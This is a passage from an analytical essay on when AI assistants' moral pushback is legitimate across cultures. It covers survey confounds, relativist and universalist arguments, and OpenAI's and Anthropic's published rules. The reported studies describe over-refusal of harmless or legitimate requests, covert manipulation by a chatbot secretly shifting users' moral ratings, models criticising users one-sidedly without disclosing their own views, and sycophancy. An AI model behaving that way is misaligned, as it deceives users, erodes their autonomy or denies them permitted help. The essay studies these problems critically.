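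Some differences between languages may not appear until a business gives the assistant its own instructions. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on harmless requests that look harmful. Llama 3.1 refused about 17% of them in French and 16% in German, averaged over five topics. When the researchers added an opening that placed the request in a supreme-court context, the rates rose to 46% in French and 52% in German. Another model, Apertus, became much more cautious in French than in German.

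### Comparing people who receive different replies

These findings create a problem for anyone comparing how users in different countries respond to pushback. Suppose a company asks its Indian and American users to rate the assistant's criticism out of seven, and the Indians, writing in Hindi, give it a point more. The Indians may be more willing to accept criticism, or the assistant may have criticised them more gently. The gap combines the two:

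observed gap = difference between the people + difference between the replies

To separate them, researchers could take one reply the assistant wrote in Hindi and one it wrote in English, translate each into the other language, and show both to people in both countries. The table gives invented ratings for two possible results.

| | Reply first written in Hindi | Reply first written in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
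| Result 1: Indians | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Result 1: Americans | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Result 2: Indians | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Result 2: Americans | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In ordinary use, Indians writing in Hindi would see only the first reply and Americans only the second. Under the first result, the company would see average ratings of 5.5 from Indians and 4.5 from Americans. It might conclude that Indians are more accepting, although the two groups react identically to each reply. Under the second result, it would see 4.5 from both groups and might conclude that they are equally accepting, although Indians rate each reply a point lower than Americans do. Differences between the replies can therefore create a false appearance of cultural difference or hide a real one.

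Some of the evidence on what users want may be skewed by differences in how assistants behave across languages. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, each person's worries about overrestriction or sycophancy may partly reflect how Claude had behaved in their own language. If Claude is more deferential in Arabic, Arabic speakers might complain about sycophancy more than others do, even if everyone dislikes flattery equally. The Latin Americans who were more willing to call a chatbot "disrespectful" had talked to it in Spanish or Portuguese, and its replies may have differed from the English ones in unmeasured ways. OpenAI's ranking study is less affected by this problem because its participants all judged prepared replies in English.

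Comparisons between countries often involve different models. A survey in mainland China, for instance, would mostly record reactions to assistants other than Claude. If Chinese users of DeepSeek reported less moral criticism from their assistant than American users of ChatGPT did, the cause could be the model, the language, the law or what people choose to ask about.

Even an accurate translation can change how critical an assistant's reply sounds. "I don't agree that duty requires this" may sound mild in English and harsh in Japanese. Researchers could keep the meaning the same, which would show how people react to the same policy in different languages. Or they could adjust the wording until local readers found the criticism equally strong, which would show whether people differ in how much criticism they accept. Bilingual readers could rate how critical each version sounds, though those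 who grew up with both languages may not hear them as most speakers do.

In studies of everyday use, researchers can record the assistant's replies but not control them. For each conversation, they would need to label whether the assistant complied, reframed, criticised or refused, and how directly it spoke, and have people who know the language check the labels. They could then compare Hindi and English speakers who had received similar criticism over similar requests. Even then, users influence the replies they get. An assistant may give way to people who argue and keep criticising those who don't, so similar final replies could follow different conversations.

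## Whether acceptance makes pushback legitimate

Suppose researchers solved these problems and found that most German users accept criticism of the message to the sister, while most Indian users don't. A company might conclude that its assistant is entitled to criticise the message in Germany but not in India. A survey alone wouldn't justify that conclusion; the company would also need an argument that acceptance makes pushback legitimate. Experiments can help by showing when acceptance is a poor guide to whether pushback is legitimate. Each experiment described here took place in a single country or tested models without users, so together they provide only indirect evidence about differences between societies.

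### The relativist argument

A relativist could argue as follows:

1. Pushback is legitimate only if the people who receive it could accept it.
2. The terms on which people could accept it differ between societies.
3. So the legitimacy of the same pushback differs between societies.

The requirement in step 1 is attractive because nobody elected an AI company to supervise how people treat their families. If the company's assistant questions people's values anyway, it should at least do so on terms they could accept.

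However, meeting the requirement is necessary for pushback to be legitimate, but not sufficient. If Indian users could not accept a criticism, it would be illegitimate in India. Even if German users could accept the same criticism, it might still be illegitimate in Germany for another reason, such as resting on a false claim about the sister.

"Could accept" also has to mean the same thing throughout. If it means "do accept", surveys can show that societies differ, but the requirement becomes implausible, because a man who resents all criticism could make every criticism of him illegitimate. The requirement is more plausible if the phrase means "would have no good reason to reject", but then surveys no longer show that societies differ, because the brother may hate the question "How would your sister read this?" and still have no good reason to reject it.

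The requirement is also a universal principle. In *Morality* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Williams criticised people who claim that right and wrong are relative to a society and then conclude that nobody should interfere with other societies, which is itself a universal rule. The argument above avoids this mistake only if its defenders admit that step 1 applies everywhere, including in societies where elders correct the young without asking what the young could accept. Once they admit that, they need a reason to reject other universal principles.

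### When acceptance is a poor guide

Sharma and colleagues measured how often users let Claude make moral judgements for them, for example by asking who was right in a quarrel and adopting the answer. Anthropic puts the rate at about one conversation in 70 for mild cases, one in 210 for moderate ones and one in 2,100 for severe ones, such as a user who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. The 1.5 million conversations included 7,883 moderate or severe cases. Nearly all these users had asked for a verdict rather than receiving uninvited pushback, and they rarely disputed it. The verdict was most often about someone else in their lives, who had no chance to reply.

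Users rated such conversations above average overall, but below average when there were signs that they had adopted a judgement at odds with their own values or acted against those values. The researchers found no such change of values in their main sample, though they could detect one only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

An assistant can also change people's moral judgements without seeming unusual. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Participants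 liked this chatbot about as much as a neutral one and found it about as convincing.

The sample was small, and only 26 people gave a rating low enough for the chatbot to push it up. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate again. The average rating with the neutral chatbot stayed steady, but it combined high and low ratings, so drift in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out.

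Even an assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone may affect what people care about. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. One concerned a 23-year-old who was the main carer for a younger sibling but had signed a lease two hours away. Before writing about their second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

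After each dilemma, participants answered a questionnaire about their values. The researchers scored each value relative to the person's average answer and combined the scores:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers tradition and security, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. A higher personal focus score means that people give more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. Compared with reading the list, a conversation raised personal focus by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the increase came from self-enhancement, and people didn't report a comparable fall in concern for others.

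The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. But a brief shift could still matter to someone who makes a decision about a job or sends a message right afterwards. Participants' opinions of the assistant did not reliably predict how far their priorities moved, so asking whether they liked or trusted it would not have revealed the effect. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading, which may have contributed to the effect.

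A third kind of evidence concerns what assistants leave unsaid. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 questions without agreed answers. They first made each model choose a side, and then, in new conversations, told it which way a user leaned. AI judges scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for the side the model had chosen. The researchers combined two scores:

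model's influence = (a + b) / 2

user's influence = (a − b) / 2

Here *a* is the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and *b* is the score when the user leans the other way. A model that always follows the user scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is zero. A model that always argues for its own side scores 4 both times, so the user's influence is zero.

When Pradhan and colleagues asked the models to argue for a particular side, every model could do so with almost no trace of which side it had chosen itself. But when a user wanted help thinking a question through, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies if the models had chosen the other side, and in 16% if they had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't mention having a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed having one in 42% of its critical replies, and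 Grok 4.6 in 1%. Every model's own position had more than four times as much influence on moral questions as on public policy questions.

Leaving out "I think" doesn't by itself make a one-sided argument deceptive. But users who see only one reply can't tell that they would have been criticised less if they had leaned the other way. If a model's replies favour the sister's freedom, a brother who appeals to duty may get objections that a brother who urges her to leave would not. The study used only English and didn't measure the effect on users.

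If someone accepts an assistant's criticism without knowing that it favours one side, their acceptance is little evidence of whether they would accept that bias. A relativist could reply that only informed acceptance counts, which would make the requirement more plausible, but hardly any existing data from different countries measures informed acceptance.

### People the argument leaves out

Judging pushback by what a society accepts can disadvantage people who disagree with the majority. Suppose most people in a country think parents should choose whom their children marry, and a woman there asks an assistant for help declining a match. If the legitimacy of pushback depends on what her society accepts, the assistant could defend her parents' authority based on a majority view that she probably doesn't share.

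A relativist could avoid this by saying that pushback is legitimate only if the particular user could accept it. That would protect the woman, but legitimacy would no longer depend on her country. It would also let a bully veto any criticism.

Following local rules can also mean siding with the people who made them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models from seven families declined 75% of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The cases were invented, but they show how an assistant could fail a dissenter without expressing a moral view.

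Some people's acceptance reflects the choices available to them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes people who, like the fox in the fable, stop wanting what they can't have. If the sister says she doesn't want the job, she may have learned long ago not to want things her family would forbid. In that case, her contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair, and so is her annoyance at an assistant that questions it.

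But outsiders could use this idea to dismiss any preference they dislike. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan argued that women who follow restrictive customs often bargain knowingly, accepting some rules in return for things they value. One could also doubt the preference of a woman in an individualist society who says she doesn't want to live near her parents, when her career has never allowed it. An assistant can't tell from a short request how someone formed a preference. It can ask the sister, "Would you still want to stay if your brother shared the care?" without assuming that her answer isn't really hers.

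The brother's request raises another problem, because the argument is based only on acceptance by the people who receive pushback. The sister would receive the message but not the assistant's comment on it, so her view wouldn't count even though the decision affects her most. Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that aligning AI requires treating people's claims fairly, and that aiming to be helpful, honest and harmless isn't enough. If an assistant's conduct has to be justifiable to everyone it affects, the brother's acceptance alone can't determine whether pushback is legitimate. The assistant also can't assume that the sister would welcome its help, since she might agree with her brother or think that a family quarrel is none of its business.

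### Harm, risk and disagreement

The relativist argument is weakest when a request would seriously harm someone else. If the brother wants to threaten to hide his sister's passport, his neighbours' approval doesn't reduce the harm to her. Social norms may affect how the assistant should word its refusal, but they aren't a substitute for her consent.

Acceptance matters more when people risk only their own interests. If the sister asks for an email declining the job, most of the consequences fall on her, and she can decide to accept them. But her own acceptance matters more here than her society's. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users have authorised from goals that others impose on them, and argues that opposing paternalism doesn't require treating every preference as equally good. If she had earlier asked the assistant to question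 any decision she made out of guilt, it would have her permission to do so.

The relativist argument is strongest when there is moral disagreement but no clear harm. Suppose somebody wants a eulogy praising a grandfather for never questioning his own father. An assistant might value independence more than deference, but the eulogy harms nobody. A universalist could also recommend writing it without comment, because people have a strong interest in mourning by their own values.

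But people disagree about which cases belong in this last group. If a family wants an invitation to a wedding where men and women sit apart, some readers will think the seating demeans women, and others that mixed seating would violate the guests' modesty. So a company that decides what counts as harm has already decided much of the dispute.

### Principles for everyone

Universalists can appeal to human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to leave any country and return to one's own. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) includes a similar right, but also a duty to respect one's parents at all times and support them in case of need. Both texts could support an objection to hiding the passport, and the Charter could also support an objection to stopping the parents' money without warning. But neither forbids asking a sister to stay at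 home. Rights therefore justify pushback against some extreme requests but leave many family disagreements unsettled.

T. M. Scanlon offers a more general test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burden it places on that person with the burdens the alternatives would place on others.

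If the principle were that assistants should never question how a user treats anyone else, the sister could object that it lets her brother use a tireless assistant to pressure her. If assistants should instead refuse whenever their makers disagree with a user's values, users could object that they would depend on strangers' approval. It seems harder to reject a principle that lets an assistant mention a serious burden on someone else once and then help, unless the request would cause grave harm. Under that principle, the brother has to read one unwelcome sentence, and his sister gains a small chance that he will consider her side.

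Scanlon's theory allows for cultural differences, because the same principle can require different acts where customs differ. Showing respect might require a plain question in one place and an indirect one in another. A universalist can therefore agree with much of the relativist's evidence while denying that a society can make the sister's interests irrelevant.

Critics might reply that the word "reasonable" already favours liberal values. If the brother counts as unreasonable just because he puts duty above choice, the test is circular. Scanlon's defenders would have to explain, without simply repeating that choice matters more, why the brother's position burdens the sister too much.

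In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that on fundamental political matters, citizens should justify the use of state power with reasons that people of other religions and philosophies could reasonably be expected to accept. He called this *public reason*. An assistant following it wouldn't tell a believer that God doesn't exist, or a nonbeliever that God demands obedience to parents. But Rawls did not apply this duty to ordinary discussion in places such as churches, universities and clubs, and a conversation about a sister's job seems closer to that kind of discussion.

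In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) extends Rawls's theory to AI that helps run a society's main institutions, and argues that such systems must meet a standard of public justification. This standard would clearly apply to a system that decides welfare claims, but might not apply to an assistant drafting a family message. If most of a country relied on the same assistant for moral advice, however, it would be harder to treat that advice as one opinion among many.

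In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that liberal societies should tolerate some non-liberal ones if they honour basic human rights and consult their members. A company could similarly have its assistant object to violations of a short list of rights everywhere and defer to local norms on other matters. But Rawls was writing about relations between peoples, whereas an assistant answers individuals. A woman who wants to decline a marriage might get little help if the company's rule is to respect her society.

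Google DeepMind (2020) describes Gabriel's proposals for choosing principles for AI despite moral disagreement. One is to seek an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are a promising example because people can find support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Another is a *veil of ignorance*, where people choose principles without knowing their own position. Someone who might turn out to be the brother, the sister or a parent would have reason to protect all three. A third, *social choice*, combines people's views into a collective decision.

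According to the summary *AI, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel looks for principles that people can share because building a single moral doctrine into powerful technology would impose it on people who disagree and could lead to domination. But Daniel Bashir objects that Gabriel mostly doesn't address who would control the procedure for choosing these principles, or who would put them into practice.

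### A foreign company's morality

A central question in decolonial writing on AI is who has control. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that AI can continue colonial patterns of power, including exploiting workers and testing systems on people with little protection. Kush Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024) extends this criticism to the values that companies build into models. It draws on the Hindu idea that some duties depend on a person's circumstances, and argues for including moral traditions that companies have left out.

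Rahman and colleagues cite many audits that found that commercial models most closely match the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. Given these findings, an American company whose assistant tells an Indian man that family duty is unfair may resemble a colonial official who thought it his job to civilise people.

A criticism can be correct even if a foreigner makes it. Narayan argued in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997) that feminists in the developing world draw their criticisms from their own experience, though people often dismiss them as Westernised. An Indian feminist could object to the brother's message in the same words as the assistant. But she would have to persuade people who can answer her, while a company can apply its view in millions of conversations at once and its users can't vote it out. The decolonial objection can therefore still apply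 when the criticism is correct.

Deferring to local custom can repeat colonial patterns too. In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), Mahmood Mamdani described how colonial governments in Africa ruled through chiefs and enforced an official version of custom. A company that used a survey to define "Indian values" and applied them to every Indian user might similarly impose an official version on Indians who disagree with it. The objection therefore supports giving people in each society some control over an assistant's rules and a way to challenge them, rather than replacing a fixed American morality with a fixed Indian one.

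### Who is an assistant to criticise anyone?

A user can accept a principle and still deny that an assistant has standing to apply it to them. Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019) discusses four conditions philosophers have proposed for having the standing to blame a wrongdoer: the critic isn't a hypocrite, isn't involved in the wrong, has good grounds for thinking the person is to blame, and has some business getting involved.

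Todd distinguishes two replies to criticism that people often confuse. "Mind your own business" means the critic shouldn't speak up, even if the criticism is justified. "Who are you to blame me?" means the critic isn't entitled even to feel indignant, usually because he does the same thing himself. Todd argues that this deeper kind of standing depends only on the critic's commitment to the values behind the criticism. The critic's involvement in a wrong matters when it shows that he lacks that commitment.

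The brother made the message partly the assistant's business when he asked for help with it. A human ghostwriter could reasonably comment on a letter that a postal worker should deliver without reading. But the assistant knows only his side of the story, so its grounds for blaming him are weak. And if it has already written five messages pressing the sister to stay, he could fairly ask why it objects to the sixth.

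Hypocrisy is harder to judge in an assistant, because it has no family of its own to treat badly. If standing to criticize depends on commitment to values, an assistant has it only if it can be committed to something. An assistant doesn't seem committed if it calls the message unfair in English but praises it in Hindi, or if it withdraws its objection as soon as the brother argues. Consistency would be some evidence of commitment, although a program could apply a rule consistently without caring about it.

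*Chatbot apologies* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that chatbots can have standing at all. It argues that a chatbot can't really apologise, because it isn't the right kind of agent for moral relations and can't make plans or sustain long-term relationships. Blame also seems to be part of such relations, so a similar argument might apply to it. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr regards AI as a tool built by people with their own interests, often corporate ones. On this view, the relevant standing is the company's, and a user could ask whether the company treats its workers as fairly as its assistant urges him to treat his sister.

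On the other side, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that AI systems' behaviour can show a "quality of will" for which we could blame them. If so, perhaps an AI system could also have the commitment that standing to blame others requires. But their argument is about whether an AI can deserve blame, and many people who deserve blame lack that standing.

An assistant may not need this kind of standing for much of its pushback. A book can give readers reasons to change how they treat their families, even if it has no standing to blame them. Telling the brother "This asks her to carry alone a duty that belongs to both of you" gives him a reason he can assess for himself, while "You should be ashamed of this" blames him. Doubts about standing are therefore a stronger objection to blaming users than to giving them reasons, though users may hear blame even when the assistant only gives reasons.

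### Conditions for legitimate pushback

These arguments suggest some conditions for legitimate pushback that don't depend on deciding whether relativism is true. One is that an assistant should be open about when it disagrees and when its own position affects its advice, so that users know what they are accepting. It should never secretly weaken a draft because it disapproves. But openness doesn't remove the assistant's influence. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which warning people that an AI was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but didn't reliably reduce its effect on them.

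An assistant should also give reasons that the user can examine. Reasons based on the user's own values are the easiest to accept. If the brother wants his parents to be safe, the assistant could ask who would help them if his sister stayed but became exhausted. But *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant relying only on users' own principles may become an echo chamber. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) argues that truths don't all fit into one neat system, and that this counts against personalised AI moral advisers and limits general-purpose ones too. An assistant could therefore start with reasons based on the brother's values and add one from outside them, such as his sister's wish to decide for herself.

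The assistant's objections should also be even-handed. A company could check this by comparing the assistant's replies to the requests about the sister and the parents. One objection can be stronger than the other, because one message might do more harm, but the company should be able to explain the difference by more than a preference for freedom over duty.

The user should normally be able to proceed. When only the user's own interests are at stake, or nobody is clearly at risk, an assistant can help, with or without a brief comment first. Serious harm to someone else can justify a refusal. Ordinary family pressure falls between these cases, and an assistant can give some weight to both people by objecting once, clearly, and then helping.

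Finally, someone must be accountable for the pushback. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that when chatbots stand in for human care, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for a bad response. Responsibility could also be unclear when an assistant misjudges a family. A user who thinks this has happened can argue with the assistant, but only the company can change the rule for other families.

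## Whether one policy can serve every country

A company that accepted those conditions for legitimate pushback would still have to decide whether to apply them the same way in every country. The published rules that OpenAI and Anthropic train their assistants to follow are direct evidence of what the companies intend. No published experiment appears to have compared worldwide policies, so any claim about which one users would accept is an inference.

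### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their assistants

Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, told The Verge in 2025 that no single set of standards would please everyone in the world. OpenAI's Model Spec therefore contains a small number of rules that users and businesses can't change, mostly about serious harm and breaking the law, and many defaults that they can change.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply helps with the plan, while a bad one moralises by beginning with ethical questions for the user to consider. By the same reasoning, the assistant shouldn't make a man justify himself before it drafts the message telling his sister to turn down the job.

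OpenAI's latest Model Spec, announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, clearly allows the model some comment on a user's choices. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made, which would mean "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Mowshowitz understands OpenAI to be saying that the model should warn people who are being foolish and then let them be foolish.

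The email warning appeals to what the user himself may think tomorrow, while the tobacco questions apply a standard he hasn't expressed. So OpenAI's rules seem to support "You may regret how this sounds to her" more clearly than "It's unfair to ask this of her."

The sister's interests count too. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists care as one of the five values, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. But the brother and sister may belong to communities with different norms, or disagree about the norms of the one they share. This would be a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

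On moral questions, the 2025 versions of the Model Spec generally told the assistant to describe laws, customs and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but to be clear that acts such as slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI presented this as a way to help people make their own best decisions without pushing an agenda. An assistant following that rule could tell the brother that people disagree about how much adult children owe their parents, but it wouldn't normally tell him which side is right.

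Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) reaches similar conclusions but leaves more to Claude's judgement. It treats unrequested moralising as a fault and tells Claude to respect people's choices by default, including choices Claude wouldn't make. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour the user's autonomy. Claude may decline a request, but it shouldn't deliberately weaken a draft and present it as its best work.

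Anthropic wants Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It says this doesn't mean pleasing everyone or never taking a stance. "Could reasonably accept" raises the same problem as the relativist argument, because somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable.

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues note that the constitution names Claude as its main audience. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. A user in Nairobi who objects to a reply may therefore find it easier to show that ChatGPT broke a rule than that Claude judged badly.

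Neither document sets different values for different countries. Both describe how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### How far a local version can differ

OpenAI reports that governments want AI systems adapted to their countries. The one pilot it named in its February 2026 post on localization was a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that uses local curricula and teaching methods. Under the rules in that post, OpenAI may change the language or tone of a local version but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". So a local version could mention paid carers to the brother more gently, but it couldn't hide that they exist, even if officials thought families should do the caring.

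This rule doesn't clearly cover value pushback, because "This asks her to carry the duty alone" is a judgement about fairness, though a broader rule might. OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction in the Model Spec one of five levels of authority. It let localization override only the lowest level, called *guidelines*, except to comply with the law. Guidelines are weak defaults, such as not swearing, which the assistant can drop when the context suggests it. An Indian version could therefore apply the default about social norms differently from a German one only if that default is a guideline.

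These rules give individual users more freedom than governments. Objectivity is a default that a user can switch off by asking, so the brother could request a one-sided essay on why daughters should care for their parents. His government couldn't make ChatGPT give that answer by default to everyone, including his sister. This seems right, because the brother knows he asked for one side, while his sister wouldn't know that somebody had chosen it for her.

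However, OpenAI makes this promise only for products it offers directly to the public. It encourages but doesn't require businesses that build on its models, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principle. A ministry could probably build a family advice service that always favoured duty to parents, if it followed OpenAI's usage policies and *red lines*, which include bans on manipulation and on undermining human autonomy. OpenAI points out that people can always turn to its own products for a transparent version, but that helps only people who can get ChatGPT and suspect that the ministry's service is one-sided.

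Anthropic's constitution has a similar gap. It covers the company's main, general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built for a single government might be one of them.

### Rules that governments set

China has the best-known national rules on what generative AI may produce. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

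These rules also limit refusals. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, companies must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and customs, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse every question about China.

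Democratic governments also set terms for AI models. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, but a company might find it cheaper to train one model for both the government and the public.

Companies sometimes restrict their assistants without being ordered to. Before India's 2024 general election, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections there, as it did in other countries that were voting. The policy was the same across countries but depended on whether an election was coming, so Indians and Brazilians could get different answers in the same week without Google having different values for each country.

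These rules have little to do with the brother and sister, for whom ordinary family law matters more. In India, Singapore and China, elderly parents who can't support themselves can claim maintenance from their adult children, while Sweden puts no such duty on children. An assistant that mentions this to a user who plans to stop the monthly money is adding a fact, not criticising the user's values. A uniform policy doesn't require identical replies. If a company told its assistant in every country to mention legal duties that users may have overlooked, the assistant would reply differently in Singapore and in Sweden.

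### Four possible policies

Suppose a company wants its assistant to help with requests that would seriously burden another person, but to mention the burden once first. The company could do this in at least four ways. In the table, Germany and India stand for any two countries whose majorities disagree with each other about family duty.

| Policy | Message telling the sister to stay | Message stopping the parents' money |
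| --- | --- | --- |
| One uniform policy | One plain comment about the burden on her, then the draft | One plain comment about what the parents will live on, then the draft |
| Fixed core, local manner | The same point everywhere, worded as local readers find natural, then the draft | The same point everywhere, worded as local readers find natural, then the draft |
| Defaults set by country | Comment and draft in Germany, draft alone in India | Draft alone in Germany, comment and draft in India |
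| Settings chosen by each user | Comment and draft, or draft alone if the user has turned comments off | Comment and draft, or draft alone if the user has turned comments off |

The best argument for a uniform policy is that nobody's protection depends on local opinion. The assistant makes the same comment on behalf of a woman whose neighbours think daughters should never leave home as it does for a woman in Berlin. Outsiders can also check one rule more easily than 150.

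But the people who write and test the rule have a culture too. If they notice damage to a career more readily than damage to parents, the assistant will comment more often on the message to the sister. Users in countries where that sort of message is common would then get more pushback than others, even though the company never intended this. Comparing replies to the two requests would help reveal the difference, but only if people from several countries judged which burdens were serious.

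Under a *fixed core with local manner*, the assistant makes the same objection everywhere but words it differently. Of the four policies, this is the closest to OpenAI's approach to localization. At its best, it lets the brother hear the same concern about his sister in a form he can listen to, which might be a statement in one country ("This leaves all the caring to her") and a question in another ("How would you share the work if she stayed?"). The company would need to test the wording with local readers, because guesses based on collectivism can be wrong. In one comparison, Chinese participants were more willing than American participants to give critical feedback.

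The main danger is that a softer tone removes the objection. The brother could read the question about sharing the work as a request for practical details, and answer that his wife will do the cooking. Changing the tone can also change what a model tells people. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to be warmer and found that they made more mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Their experiments concerned facts, but a model that defers to users on facts might well also defer to them on whether a message is fair.

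A company could check for this by asking readers in each country what the assistant had objected to. If nine in ten German readers but only four in ten Japanese readers could answer, the wording would have affected whether readers understood the objection as well as how it was delivered.

Setting defaults by country is the best answer to the complaint that a foreign company is imposing its morality, provided that people in each country help choose them. Taiwan's digital ministry, for example, has organised public deliberations on AI policy, and a similar assembly could discuss when an assistant should comment on family matters. A default based only on a government decision or an opinion poll would be a weaker answer, because people who disagreed would have had no chance to argue against it.

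The main failure of country-specific policies is that they treat people as typical of their country. This produces odd results when a family lives in two countries. Suppose a brother in Chennai and his sister, who has moved to Toronto on a trial contract, use the same assistant. He asks for a message telling her that duty requires her to come home, and the assistant drafts it without comment. When she asks for help replying that she won't, the assistant supports her too. Each may take this support as impartial, but the company has sided with the majority view in each sibling's country during the same quarrel.

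The strongest argument for user settings is that they let people consent to pushback. A man who has asked the assistant to challenge him can't easily complain of paternalism when it does. A religious user could ask it to leave her faith alone but be blunt about her spending, which no default set by country could anticipate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* already mention controls for ChatGPT's tone, warmth and emoji. A setting for pushback would be different, because a user can want a warm assistant that disagrees with him.

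The sister doesn't choose her brother's settings, however. If he turns comments off, he gives up a warning that was partly for her benefit. A company could let users turn off all comments about their own lives, but let them only shorten a comment to one sentence when it concerns a serious burden on someone else. That would again make a small part of the policy the same for everyone, and raise the question of who decides which burdens are serious.

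### How much a person's country reveals

Another objection to country defaults is that people in the same country differ a great deal. The following calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much of the variation in acceptance of value pushback lies between countries.

Imagine giving everyone in the world a score for how readily they accept value pushback. Suppose that differences between countries' averages account for 10% of the variance in these scores, and differences between people in the same country account for the other 90%. If the total variance is 1, the standard deviations are:

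between countries: √0.10 = 0.316

within a country: √0.90 = 0.949

If one country's average is one between-country standard deviation below the world average and another's is one above it, their averages are −0.316 and +0.316, a difference of 0.632. If we pick one person at random from each country, the expected difference between them is also 0.632. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two within-country variances, or 1.8, so its standard deviation is 1.342.

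z = 0.632 / 1.342 = 0.471

If scores follow a bell curve in each country, a randomly chosen person from the less accepting country will be more accepting than a randomly chosen person from the other about 32% of the time. If the countries did not differ, the figure would be 50%. For comparison, a randomly chosen woman is taller than a randomly chosen man less than 10% of the time.

The result depends on the assumed 10%.

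| Share of variance between countries | How often the person from the less accepting country is more accepting |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 18% |

Research on values suggests that 10% is a reasonable guess for the share of variation that lies between countries. In 2011, the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz examined three sets of survey data, covering 67, 19 and 62 countries. They found that people in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about the importance of most values. Most of the variation was between people in the same country, and for a typical value about a tenth was between countries. They concluded that the evidence contradicts strong claims that culture determines values.

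But they found that only *conformity* values looked like a good measure of a shared national culture. In Schwartz's questionnaire, these values include obedience and honouring parents and elders. So country might predict reactions to pushback about the sister or the parents better than reactions to pushback about, say, ambition. This is an inference, since people who hold the same view of duty can react differently when an assistant questions it.

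A user's country can help a company choose a default even if it is an imperfect guide to what that user will accept. Suppose the company wants the assistant to comment for everybody who is more accepting than the world average and to stay silent for everybody else. About 63% of people are above that average in the more accepting of the two countries, and about 37% are in the less accepting one. A single worldwide default, whether to comment or to stay silent, would therefore suit half the people in the two countries combined, while a separate default for each country would suit about 63%.

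Most countries are closer to the average than these two. If the countries' averages also follow a bell curve and every country has equal weight, defaults set by country would suit about 60% of people overall, up from 50%. Asking each user one question about what they want could do better, even if people answered carelessly. If the answers had a correlation of 0.6 with people's true acceptance, acting on them would suit about 70%.

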